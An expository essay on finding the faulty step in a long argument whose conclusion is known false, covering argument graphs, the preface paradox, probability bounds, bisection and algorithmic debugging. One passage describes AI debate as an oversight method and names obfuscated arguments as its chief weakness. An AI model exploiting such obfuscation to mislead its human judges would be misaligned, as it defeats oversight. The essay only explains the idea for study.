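# Locating the faulty step in a long argument whose conclusion is known to be false

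## The problem: a false conclusion and an unknown fault

A person can learn that an argument's conclusion is false before knowing what is wrong with the argument. A mathematician may find a counterexample to a theorem that already has a published proof, or a student may finish a derivation in which every line looks fine and get a number that disagrees with the answer book. Both have a refutation, meaning evidence that the conclusion is false, but they still have to find where the reasoning failed. Programmers call the corresponding task debugging, and language model researchers call it error localization or failure attribution. The task has become practically important in AI research because people now want to check long arguments written by AI systems that may understand the subject better than they do.

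### Arguments as graphs of steps

An argument graph represents an argument as points joined by arrows. Each point is a step, which consists of one claim and its inputs, the earlier claims from which the author derives it. A premise is a step with no inputs. An arrow runs from each input to the claim that uses it, and the arrows never form a loop because no claim may support itself, even indirectly. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) redraws the numbered solutions of language models in this way, because a numbered list doesn't show which earlier lines a given line needs. For example, line 40 of a proof may rest only on lines 3 and 17.

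A step is faulty if it is a false premise or if its claim does not follow from its inputs, where "follow" means that the inference is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and a sound argument as a valid one with true premises. A sound argument therefore has a true conclusion, and so does an argument graph with no faulty step. All the premises in such a graph are true. If the steps are ordered so that inputs come before the claims that use them, the first derived claim follows from true inputs and is therefore true, and the same reasoning applies to each later claim, including the conclusion. So if the conclusion is false, at least one step is faulty. At least one faulty step must also be the concluding step or upstream of it, because the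 same reasoning holds after every other step is deleted.

A checker who knows only that the conclusion is false can infer only that at least one step is faulty. If an argument has eight steps, all of which feed into the conclusion, there are 256 ways to sort them into faulty and sound, and the false conclusion rules out only the one in which every step is sound. The checker may find each step convincing on its own and still know that something is wrong, which is close to what philosophers call the preface paradox.

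### A proof that 1 = 2

The lines below are a familiar example of bad algebra from Freed's *Proof that one equals two* (2002), a teaching page where students try to spot the illegal step. "True" means true for every pair of numbers that line 1 allows.

| Line | Claim | Reason | True or false | Follows from its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b, and a is not 0 | Premise | True | No inputs |
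| 2 | ab = b² | Multiply line 1 by b | True | Yes |
| 3 | ab − a² = b² − a² | Subtract a² from both sides of line 2 | True | Yes |
| 4 | a(b − a) = (b + a)(b − a) | Factor both sides of line 3 | True | Yes |
| 5 | a = b + a | Divide line 4 by b − a | False | No |
| 6 | a = a + a | Replace b by a in line 5, using line 1 | False | Yes |
| 7 | a = 2a | Add the right side of line 6 | False | Yes |
| 8 | 1 = 2 | Divide line 7 by a, which line 1 allows | False | Yes |

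The fault is in line 5. Since a equals b, the quantity b − a is zero, and nobody may divide by zero. Line 4 amounts to a × 0 = (b + a) × 0, which holds whatever a and b + a happen to be, so nothing follows from it about whether they are equal. (Freed omits the condition that a is not 0. Without it the division in line 8 would be a second illegal step.)

Philip Spencer wrote another version for the University of Toronto's mathematics site. It too has eight lines and ends in 1 = 2, but its division by zero comes in the last line. Line 7 reads 2(a² − ab) = 1(a² − ab), and line 8 cancels the bracket, which is zero. Every line before the last is true. Someone who knew only that an eight-line proof had ended in 1 = 2 could not tell which of the two proofs it was.

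Lines 6 to 8 of Freed's version are false, but the inferences that produce them are valid. If a did equal b + a, it would also equal 2a. Failures of this sort are common in long proofs. A single wrong assertion in the middle can leave everything after it what *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls "locally valid but globally unsound". Mukherjee and colleagues call line 5 a native error and lines 6 to 8 accumulation errors, meaning valid steps that depend on an earlier error. The instructions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical solutions, instead count a step as incorrect if it builds on earlier errors. Freed's proof has four incorrect lines by that rule and one by a test of validity, but the first is line 5 either way.

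The opposite combination, an invalid inference with a true output, is also possible. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, though the cancellation is invalid. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a less artificial case. A language model was asked whether a bridge mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency in a model of a violin. It answered "down" and justified this by arguing that an amplitude decreases. The answer was correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency, but the argument about amplitude did not support it.

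Whether a fault counts as a false claim or an invalid inference can also depend on how much the author wrote down. If Freed's proof had included the premise "b − a is not 0", the division in line 5 would have been valid, and the fault would have been a false premise that contradicts line 1. A checker who looks only for false statements will miss such a premise if the author leaves it unstated.

### Local checks and truth tests

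A local check tests whether a step follows from its stated inputs, whether or not those inputs are true. Spencer gives one in words for the line 2a² − 2ab = a² + ab − 2ab. The line comes from subtracting 2ab from both sides of the previous line, and subtracting the same number from equal numbers leaves equal numbers. We can see this without knowing whether the previous line is true.

A truth test checks whether an intermediate claim is true without relying on the argument for it. One example is substituting 1 for both letters in Freed's proof, which turns line 2 into 1 = 1, lines 3 and 4 into 0 = 0, and line 5 into 1 = 2. Other examples are computing a quantity by a second method and running a function to see what it returns.

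The effort of a local check depends on the size of the step and hardly at all on the length of the argument, since the checker reads only the step and its inputs. Limiting what the checker reads can also improve accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues found that language models identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when they checked each step against its own inputs. But someone must first identify those inputs, and overlooking one can make a good step look unsupported. The author must also have written the argument in small enough steps. Any written argument can be checked locally in principle, but a step that begins "it is easy to see that" may take a specialist a week to check. Checking the whole argument requires a separate check for every step.

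How hard it is to test whether a claim is true depends on the claim. Testing line 5 is trivial. Testing a lemma in the middle of a research proof may be as hard as settling the original question, and for a premise in moral philosophy there may be no such test. Many truth tests can also refute a claim but not prove it. Substituting 1 refutes line 5, because the line has to hold for all the permitted numbers, but the same substitution in line 4 gives only slight evidence that line 4 is true.

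A step that fails a local check is faulty, but a step that passes may still make a false claim, as line 7 shows. If a truth test shows that a claim is false, there is a fault in that step or in one it depends on. If the claim is true, the reasoning behind it may still be bad, as with the cancelled 6s, but the checker can accept the claim and look elsewhere for the source of the false conclusion.

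A checker with a reliable truth test can find a faulty step without examining any inferences. The checker only needs to find the first false step, which is the earliest step, in written order, that commits the argument to a false claim. This step is always faulty, because everything before it is true and a valid inference can't lead from true inputs to a false output. If the step has no inputs, it is a false premise.

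The choice of method depends mostly on whether the checker can easily test if a line is true or can only check steps locally. If a truth test is easy, it makes sense to start in the middle of the argument, and the checker need not understand how the author got there. Starting in the middle has no such advantage when only local checks are available, because a passed check on line 6 doesn't rule out a fault in any other line.

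### Detecting, locating, blaming and repairing

"Finding the error" involves at least four tasks, though people often speak of it as one. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another.

Detecting that an argument contains an error is easiest when its conclusion is already known to be false. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 numbered solutions that language models had written to 79 hard physics questions. They considered a rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the correct one. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of clean ones it passes, was 0.888, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But applying the rule does not involve reading the derivation, so it cannot locate the error.

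Identifying the first false step is harder, for people as well as machines. In a pilot for the same work, six annotators marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step, or 64% allowing a difference of one step. The drop is steep, although the pilot was small and the annotation rules were still changing. How to treat exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. Some of the difficulty is that definitions of an error differ. Yeadon and colleagues do not label a plausible claim false merely because its justification is incomplete, while *FaithSieve* (2026), which scores detection and exact location separately, looks for the earliest step that makes a proof "mathematically unreliable". A true lemma stated without proof could well count as an error under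 the second definition but not the first.

The first false step may not be the one responsible for the false conclusion. An author may make an early slip, never use it, and then make the error that matters ten lines later. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step to avoid a further, less reliable judgement about what caused what. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) attempt that judgement in *HPFA*. They keep the steps before some step k, replace step k, and have the model redo everything after it. They define the root cause as the smallest k for which some replacement leads to the right answer. Testing every step this way takes more computation as arguments grow. The responsible step can also come well before anyone notices trouble. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that a misreading of the question can look fine for several steps. In Freed's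 proof, only 1 = 2 is obviously absurd, and even line 7, a = 2a, can look fine at a glance because it holds when a is zero.

Repairing an error is a separate skill from detecting or locating it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked language models of that time to find the first mistake in solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. The best model located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in about 53% of cases, but models could often correct a mistake once they were told where it was. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use a program with separate steps for detecting an error, locating it and having the model try again from the last good step. The program has a special exit for cases in which the model detects an error but cannot locate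 it.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models, includes a benchmark of errors in 200 mathematics preprints and grades each error by the repair it needs. A minor error has a short, routine local fix that weakens no substantive claim. A serious error requires an essentially new proof or a major loss of content, if it can be repaired at all. When the conclusion is false, no repair can produce a sound argument for it, and the repaired argument proves something else, usually something weaker. For example, the correct version of line 5 is "b − a = 0 or a = b + a", which is true, but its first half only restates line 1.

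### When the checker cannot read the whole argument

The checkers discussed so far could, with patience, read every step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers AI systems whose work people can no longer judge efficiently. It discusses debate, a method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge, typically a human, rules on a small part of the dispute. The judge relies on the opponent to point to the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The first traces through the function, the second objects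 to one call to a library, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without having read the code. Irving, Christiano and Amodei base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest, and they regard its truth in any given setting as an empirical matter. The greatest threat to this claim comes from obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know to be wrong but in which neither can find the faulty step.

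## How much to suspect each step: the preface paradox and the arithmetic of small errors

The preface paradox comes from a custom in academic books, where authors usually thank their colleagues and take responsibility for any remaining errors. Some admit that errors do remain. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder, whose 1952 textbook thanks colleagues and students and then mentions "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Suppose such a book makes the assertions s₁ to sₙ, and its author believes each one. Readers sent in corrections to the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, with good reason, that this one contains a mistake, which means that s₁ to sₙ are not all true. The author therefore holds n + 1 beliefs that cannot all be true, knows this, and still seems rational in holding each of them.

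A refutation puts the checker of a long argument in the same position, with one difference. The author who expects a mistake could be wrong, since this may be the book that has none. The checker knows that at least one step is faulty. (Pierre Duhem described a similar predicament in physics, where a failed prediction counts against a whole group of assumptions at once.)

It is better to give each step a probability of being faulty than to give each claim a probability of being false, because one fault can make many later claims false, as in Freed's proof. We can then reasonably start by assuming that the faults are independent.

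### The chance that a long argument holds

If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.001 chance of being faulty, the chance that every step is sound is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A reader who trusted every step almost completely should still have expected the argument to contain a fault.

Now a refutation arrives, and the checker learns that there is at least one fault. The new probability that a given step is faulty is its old probability divided by the probability that the argument had any fault at all:

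P(step i is faulty, given at least one fault) = P(step i is faulty) / P(at least one fault)

Here that is 0.001/0.632, or about 0.0016, so each step is still about 99.84% likely to be right. The refutation has made each step only 1.6 times as suspect as before, because a fault was already likely.

| Steps that might contain the fault | Chance that all are sound, before the refutation | Chance that a given one is faulty, after it |
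|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.16% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 90% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 100% |

The table also describes a checker who works through the 1,000 steps in order with a perfect local check. Clearing the first 500 takes half of the labour and moves the suspicion of each remaining step from 0.16% to 0.25%. Only near the end does any single step look like a serious suspect. Nor does finding a fault necessarily finish the job, since a refuted argument of this length has a 42% chance of containing at least two. (These figures use only the fact that there is a fault. A false conclusion says slightly more than that, because faulty arguments sometimes reach true conclusions.)

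### Length, redundancy and Adams's bound

The worry about length is much older than the preface paradox. In "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are infallible but the people who apply them are not, so in practice "all knowledge degenerates into probability". One of his examples is that nobody is quite certain of the total of a long column of figures. If we shorten the column one entry at a time until two numbers remain, we never reach a point where probability turns into certainty. He inferred that even a single addition falls short of certainty, since if each one were certain, the total would be too.

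Hume noticed that merchants guard against error by relying on the "artificial structure" of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. He presumably meant double entry, in which two totals have to agree. He also observed that a mathematician gains confidence with each rereading of a proof, and more when friends approve it.

The philosophers Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, worked out how much doubt passes from premises to conclusions. They define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. They start from a bound Adams proved in 1965, that the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This holds because a false conclusion requires at least one false premise, and the chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum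 of their separate chances of being false. The same reasoning covers invalid inferences if we add up each step's chance of being faulty. With 1,000 steps that each have a 0.001 chance of being faulty, the sum is 1, so the bound places no limit on the conclusion's uncertainty.

Adams and Levine show that this worst case is possible whenever the conclusion depends on every premise. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an example. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. But if we infer from "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on that no ticket will win, the conclusion is certainly false. The 0.1% doubts add up to 100% because exactly one prediction fails, so no two errors coincide.

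At the other extreme, a thousand steps might be either all sound or all faulty, and the chance that all are sound would then be 0.999. The laws of probability allow anything between 0 and 0.999. The figure of 0.37 comes from the assumption of independence, which Adams and Levine regard as empirical and not derivable from logic.

Everyday reasoning from many doubtful premises often works because its conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false. Suppose that in a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 say they are Democrats. One wrong report is enough to make "Exactly 629 of them are Democrats" false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it remains true with up to 29 wrong reports. If each of the 629 reports has a 1% chance of being wrong, then by Adams and Levine's formula the safer conclusion has at most about a 21% chance of being false, however the errors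 are related. If the errors are independent, that chance is close to zero.

A proof has no such slack if its conclusion depends on every step. Mathematicians add slack by finding a second proof. If two separate proofs reach a false conclusion, each must contain a fault.

The bound also implies that if the conclusion is certainly false, the steps' probabilities of being faulty must add up to at least 1. The average step in an eight-line proof is then at least 12.5% likely to be faulty, but in a 1,000-step proof the average can be as low as 0.1%, and knowing that the conclusion is false gives the checker very little idea where to look.

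### Unequal risks and shared causes

The steps of a real argument are seldom equally risky. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 steps are routine, each with a 0.0002 chance of being faulty, and the other ten are hard, each with a 0.08 chance. The expected number of faults is still about one, and the chance that the whole argument holds is still about 0.36. Once the conclusion is known to be false, however, each hard step is 12% likely to be faulty and each routine one only 0.03%. The chance that at least one of the ten hard steps is faulty is 88%, compared with 1.6% for any ten steps when the risks were equal.

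Learning that the conclusion is false multiplies the suspicion of every step by the same factor, so a step that was 400 times as suspect as another remains so. Only the checker's earlier estimates of how likely each step is to be wrong can therefore guide the search. To inform such estimates, Hume advised keeping "a kind of history" of the occasions when one's understanding had gone wrong. For a proof, this might include the author's record with similar calculations and the number of steps that begin "clearly". The estimates can still mislead. The fatal division in Freed's proof looks as routine as the lines around it, and a reader who concentrated on difficult-looking steps could miss it.

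Shared causes of error can help the search even more. Suppose the 1,000 steps fall into ten blocks of 100, and every step in a block relies on the same reading of a definition. The author misreads each definition with probability 0.001, and a misreading makes every step in its block faulty. Each step is as reliable as in the original example, but the chance that the argument holds is now 99%, because there are only ten ways for it to go wrong. After a refutation, each step is 10% likely to be faulty. The checker has only ten definitions to look up, since checking one step in a block shows whether the whole block is sound.

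This works only if the checker knows about the connection. It is also dangerous if the checker shares the author's misreading, because all 100 steps will then pass.

### What the checker may still believe

Suppose the checker wants to use step 412 of the refuted argument in other work. The step has a 99.84% chance of being sound. The main responses to the preface paradox differ on whether the checker may still believe it.

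On Kyburg's view, a person may believe whatever is probable enough. He rejects the rule that anyone who may believe two claims may also believe their conjunction, so the checker can believe each of the 1,000 steps without believing their conjunction. Richard Foley also rejects the rule, partly because someone determined never to hold inconsistent beliefs would have to abandon many well-supported ones.

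If inconsistent beliefs are acceptable, learning that some premises lead to a falsehood may seem to give no reason to drop any of them. Adams's bound partly answers this worry. Suppose that belief requires a probability above 0.99. The uncertainties of the steps in a refuted argument must add up to at least 1, so if there are 100 steps or fewer, they can't all be above the threshold, and the checker has to stop believing at least one. With more than 100 steps, the checker may be able to go on believing them all. This seems right for long arguments, because one bad lemma shouldn't make anyone give up a thousand good ones.

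A subtler objection to the threshold is that confirming a step the checker already believes can change what else it believes. Let the threshold be 0.9, and let two independent steps each be 92% likely to be sound. The checker believes each step is sound but not that both are, because the chance of both is about 85%. If a local check then confirms the first step, the chance that both are sound rises to 92%, and the checker now believes the conjunction. Hannes Leitgeb has pressed this kind of objection, arguing that learning something a person already believed should not change what they believe. Defenders can reply that going from 92% to certainty is a real change, but that reply relies on probability rather than belief.

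Leitgeb's stability theory keeps the conjunction rule and restricts belief instead. Roughly, a person may believe a claim only if its probability would stay above one half whatever compatible information they learned. Suppose the refuted argument has exactly one faulty step, and all 1,000 steps are equally suspect. If the checker learned that the fault was in either step 412 or step 413, the probability that step 412 is sound would fall to exactly one half. The same reasoning applies to every other step, so the checker may not believe that any particular step is sound. That is a lot to give up for consistency. Leitgeb softens the restriction by letting belief depend on which possibilities a person is distinguishing, so a checker who asks only whether step 412 is sound may believe that it is. This doesn't help someone searching for the fault, who has to distinguish all 1,000 possibilities.

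Makinson's original proposal lies between these positions. It holds that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set is not, so an author who wants a rational set must change something. Makinson called this implication "perhaps unwelcome", and it doesn't show which belief to change. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) instead accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, looks for criteria for when to keep them, and partly restores conjunction as a "lossy" rule.

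Another suggestion is that the author of a long book asserts only that the vast majority of its statements are true. This suits an encyclopedia but not a proof, where one bad step can leave the conclusion unproved.

David Christensen would have the checker work with degrees of confidence. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the central claim of his 2004 book *Putting Logic in its Place* is that logic constrains how confident people should be, but not their all-or-nothing beliefs. Adams's bound is one such constraint. The checker then has no paradox to explain, because step 412 is simply 99.84% likely to be sound. That is good enough for a rough calculation, but perhaps not for designing a bridge.

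This response seems the most useful for finding a fault, because it shows the checker where to look first. In mathematics, however, the standard laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent checker could never be unsure whether an inference is valid. Adams and Levine leave aside how deductive discoveries change probabilities, calling the subject largely unexplored. In practice, the checker can treat reasoning as Hume did, as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", and learn its failure rate from experience.

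### When the refutation is in doubt

The refutation itself is often open to doubt, though the discussion so far has treated it as certain. Counterexamples can contain mistakes, and answer keys can be wrong, as some of the reference answers in one physics benchmark were.

Suppose a checker considers an argument 95% likely to be sound, and independently thinks the same of a refutation, before noticing that they conflict. They can't both be sound. The initial probability that only the argument is sound was 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the probability that only the refutation is sound was the same. The probability that neither is sound was 0.0025. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.0975, shows that the argument and the refutation each drop from 95% to about 49% likely to be sound, with a nearly 3% chance that neither is.

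How much a counterexample should lower confidence in an argument depends on how likely the argument was to be sound beforehand. If thousands of mathematicians have used a theorem, and its proof is 99.99% likely to be sound, a 95% reliable counterexample is almost certainly mistaken. The same counterexample lowers the 1,000-step argument's chance of being sound from 37% to about 3%, while the counterexample's own chance of being correct falls only to 92%.

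Even then, it makes sense to recheck the counterexample first. If this takes an hour and checking a step takes five minutes, going through all 1,000 steps would take 83 hours, and there is about one chance in thirteen that the recheck will make that search unnecessary. Rechecking is less useful when the conclusion is as plainly false as 1 = 2, or when someone has already confirmed the refutation by a different method. Repeating the same calculation has limited value, since whatever caused a mistake the first time may cause it again. The recheck should also confirm that the counterexample conflicts with the theorem, because the two may use slightly different definitions.

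A search that finds no fault is a reason to re-examine the counterexample. Suppose that the checker's local check catches 90% of faults and never raises a false alarm, and that all 1,000 steps pass. Considered on its own, the argument is now about 90% likely to be sound. When the 95% reliable counterexample is also taken into account, the argument's probability of being sound rises from 3% to 32%, and the counterexample's probability of being correct falls from 92% to 64%. The result doesn't narrow the search, because every step has passed the same test and all are equally suspect again.

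### Rejecting a conclusion without naming the fault

Sometimes the only objection to an argument is that its conclusion is incredible. G. E. Moore, an English philosopher of the early twentieth century, considered two of Hume's principles that seemed to imply that nobody can know that a pencil in plain view exists. Moore replied that he did know the pencil existed, so at least one of the principles must be false. He didn't need to say which. He was more certain that the pencil existed than he was of any philosophical principle that implied he couldn't know it.

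Most people reason in this way about Freed's proof before they find the division by zero, and they are right to. The reply is harder to accept when the argument is short. If Moore is certain about the pencil and the inference from the two principles is valid, the principles' probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so at least one principle has at least a 50% chance of being false. Someone who finds both principles compelling would have to become much less confident in at least one of them, whereas with 1,000 premises they could lower their confidence in each only slightly.

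Critics object that the reply begs the question. A sceptic who doubts the senses will not accept the sight of a pencil as evidence. The 95% calculation also relied on independence, which is missing here because the sceptic's argument attacks the grounds of the refutation. Moore's defenders answer that we also have to judge how plausible the sceptic's principles are, and that we have no reason to be more confident in them than in the pencil. That answer is unlikely to persuade a sceptic, but everyone else can still reasonably accept it.

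The more practical danger is that people can dismiss any unwelcome argument this way. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door among the other two and lets the contestant switch. Many people are certain that switching makes no difference, so they reject the correct argument that it doubles the chance of winning. Anyone can test that argument by playing the game a few hundred times with cards and counting the wins. There is no comparable test for the existence of the external world, so the Moorean can only compare their confidence that it exists with their confidence in the skeptic's premises.

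Hume's section on reason contains a good argument to try this on. After arguing that long demonstrations are merely probable, he says that each judgement needs correcting for the chance that the judge is unreliable, that this correction needs its own correction, and so on without end. Each correction lowers confidence, and "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum", so eventually no belief should remain. Hume reports that he finds no error in the argument and continues to believe things as usual, and he takes this as a sign that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. He also objects to people who dismiss such sceptical arguments without examining them.

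Later philosophers have judged Hume's argument severely. The paper *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove's verdict that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". One fault is in the arithmetic, since endless decreases need not add up to a total loss. If the first round of correction removes 5% of a person's confidence and each later round removes half the percentage of the one before, about 90% of it survives them all. Another fault is that doubt about one's own estimate may be a reason to raise it as easily as to lower it. Readers were right to refuse to give up all their beliefs even before they could identify either fault. Identifying the faults shows which parts of Hume's reasoning can stay, such as his claim about long demonstrations, which doesn't depend on the endless corrections.

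## Bisection: halving the argument until one step is left

Local checks clear a long argument one step at a time, but testing whether a single claim is true can halve the search. If the middle claim is true, the checker can move to the second half, and if it is false, to the first half. Repeating this is called bisection, and it takes ten tests on a chain of 1,024 steps.

### Halving a chain

Before halving the argument, the checker should discard every step the conclusion doesn't depend on. To find these steps, the checker starts at the conclusion and marks its inputs, then their inputs, and so on back to the premises. Whatever remains unmarked can be dropped. Programmers call this operation "slicing" when they apply it to a program. A discarded step may well be faulty, but it can't be the reason the conclusion is false.

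The simplest argument left after this is a chain, in which each claim has only the claim before it as an input. Bisection on a chain goes as follows:

1. Take a start that is true and an end that is false. The end is the conclusion. The start can be the point before the first premise, where the author has not yet asserted anything.
2. Apply a truth test to the claim halfway between them.
3. If the claim is true, make it the new start. If it is false, make it the new end.
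4. Repeat until the start and the end are neighbours. The step that produces the end is faulty.

With 1,024 steps, the stretch between start and end shrinks to 512 steps, then 256, and reaches a single step after ten tests. A million steps would need 20 tests. Freed's eight-line proof that 1 = 2 needs three tests. Line 4 is true, line 6 is false and line 5 is false, so the fault is in line 5. Lines 6 and 8 also use line 1, but this doesn't affect the search because line 1 is true. Spencer's version also takes three tests, although its fault is in the last line.

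This always works because the start is true and the end is false when the search begins, and the third instruction keeps them that way. Each test shortens the stretch between them, so they eventually become neighbours. The false claim at the end is then inferred only from the true claim at the start. A valid inference cannot lead from a true claim to a false one, so that step is faulty. If the start is still the point before the first premise, the faulty step is instead a false premise.

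The proof assumes nothing about the claims that the checker never tested, so it holds for any number of faults, but the fault that bisection finds may not be the first. Suppose the claims in an eight-step chain are true, false, false, true, true, true, false, false, and steps 2 and 7 are faulty. The checker finds that claims 4 and 6 are true and claim 7 is false, so it identifies step 7 as faulty and learns nothing about step 2. Step 7 may be the better answer for someone who wants to know why the conclusion is false. Everything after claim 4 depends on the earlier steps only through claim 4, which is true, so correcting step 2 would leave the conclusion false. Someone who needs the first faulty step has to ask at each midpoint whether every claim so far is true, which can mean testing most of the claims one by one.

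### Walking back through a graph

Most arguments branch, so a false line may rest on something much earlier than the line just before it. Finding a true line followed by a false one therefore proves little. In a graph of the argument, a false claim whose inputs are all true marks a faulty step.

A checker can always find a faulty step by working back from the conclusion. If one of the conclusion's inputs is false, the checker moves to that input and tests its inputs the same way. The graph of claims is finite and has no loops, so this process must end, and it can end only at a false claim with no false inputs. That claim is either a false premise or was invalidly inferred from true inputs.

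Shapiro (1982), in *Algorithmic program debugging*, turned this fact into a method for finding mistakes in programs. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how the debugger reruns the program and records a tree. The wrong result is at the root, and below each result are the results of the smaller computations that produced it. The debugger then shows the programmer one result at a time and asks whether it was expected. The code at fault is the piece that produced a wrong result with only right results below it.

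*Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) gives a short example in which a program that should sort the list [1, 3] returns [3, 1]. The programmer confirms that sorting [3] should give [3], denies that inserting 1 into [3] should give [3, 1], and confirms that inserting 1 into an empty list should give [1]. These answers place the fault in the rule for inserting a number into a list, without the programmer having to look at the code. The rule has "greater than or equal" where it needs "less than or equal".

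Shapiro proposed two orders for the questions. In single stepping, the debugger starts at the bottom of the tree and works up. In divide-and-query, it asks about a result whose subtree is as close as possible to half of the remaining tree. It then discards that subtree if the result is right, or everything outside it if the result is wrong. Caballero and colleagues show that the tree left after either removal always contains a fault, and that any fault in it was also a fault in the original tree.

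Insa and Silva compared the two orders on 28 programs, treating each computation in turn as the faulty one. On average, single stepping required checking about 51% of the results, and divide-and-query about 15%. The 15% average understates the gain for long computations because it includes small programs, and no method can save much in a program with only five results. In their largest example, with 4,619 results, divide-and-query needed about 13 questions and single stepping about 2,310. The number of questions also depends on the shape of the tree. Another program had 1,357 results, which eleven yes-or-no answers could in principle tell apart, but divide-and-query needed about 74 questions. This can happen when one result has many direct children in the tree, because no single question then splits the tree evenly.

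Insa and Silva also let the programmer weight each computation by how likely it is to be faulty, so that a question halves the total suspicion rather than just the number of results. Weighting helps with arguments too. Suppose there is exactly one fault in the 1,000-step argument where ten hard steps carry most of the risk. Bisection by step count needs ten tests. The uncertainty about where the fault lies is only 5.2 bits, and according to Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, a search by comparisons can come within two tests of that figure on average. Halving the suspicion would therefore take between five and about seven tests on average.

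Algorithmic debugging has still had little success outside universities. Caballero and colleagues mainly blame the time and memory needed to build the trees, but the questions can also be very hard to answer. In one case, a user debugging a compiler was asked to judge a result more than 1,400 lines long.

### Choosing a midpoint in a branching history

The best-known use of bisection is in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a software project. Its "git bisect" command helps a developer find the version that introduced a bug. The developer names one good version and one bad one, and Git picks a version in between to test. In the manual's example, searching 675 candidate versions takes roughly ten more tests.

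The versions form a graph because developers split a project into branches and later merge them. *Theoretical analysis of git bisect* (Courtiel, Dorbec and Lecoq, 2023) describes how Git chooses a midpoint. For each of the n remaining candidates, Git counts that version and its ancestors among the candidates. If the count is x, testing the version leaves x candidates if it is bad and n − x if it is good. Git picks the version for which the smaller of x and n − x is largest.

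No strategy can guarantee success in fewer than log₂ n tests. If every version has at most two parents, git bisect needs at most about 1.71 times that, or 17 tests for 1,024 versions. With up to five parents, the limit rises to 38 tests. Courtiel and colleagues also construct a history with very large merges in which ten tests are enough but git bisect can use 511. They regard this as a minor problem for software, where developers discourage large merges. It is a bigger problem for arguments, because a claim may easily cite five lemmas and a proof by cases may join dozens in one line. If the conclusion draws directly on all the other n − 1 claims, and those have no inputs, the checker may have to test every one.

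A more serious difference is that Courtiel and colleagues assume a bug persists in every later version, so a good version clears all of its ancestors. In an argument, a true claim can follow from a false one, so a true step doesn't clear the steps before it. The argument below concerns the number of Wednesdays in 1900 and 1901. The calendar shows 104, so the conclusion in step 11 is false. The last column gives the number of steps upstream of each step, including the step itself.

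| Step | Claim | Inputs | True or false | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January 1900 was a Monday | None | True | 1 |
| 2 | 1900 is divisible by 4 | None | True | 1 |
| 3 | 1900 was a leap year | 2 | False | 2 |
| 4 | 1900 had 366 days | 3 | False | 3 |
| 5 | 1900 had 52 Wednesdays | 1, 4 | True | 5 |
| 6 | 1 January 1901 was a Wednesday | 1, 4 | False | 5 |
| 7 | 1901 is not divisible by 4 | None | True | 1 |
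| 8 | 1901 had 365 days | 7 | True | 2 |
| 9 | 1901 had 53 Wednesdays | 6, 8 | False | 8 |
| 10 | 1 January 1902 was a Thursday | 6, 8 | False | Discarded |
| 11 | The two years had 105 Wednesdays | 5, 9 | False | 10 |

The fault is in step 3, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Every other step is sound. Step 5 is true even though it rests on the false step 4, because a year that starts on a Monday has 52 Wednesdays whether it has 365 or 366 days.

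The conclusion doesn't depend on step 10, so the checker drops it, leaving ten candidates. A checker who ignored the arrows and halved the list by line number would find steps 5 and 8 true and step 9 false, and wrongly blame step 9. Git's rule does no better here. Steps 5 and 6 tie as the best midpoint. If the checker tests step 5 first, finding it true clears steps 1 to 4 too. The checker then finds step 8 true and step 6 false, and blames step 6, which is also sound.

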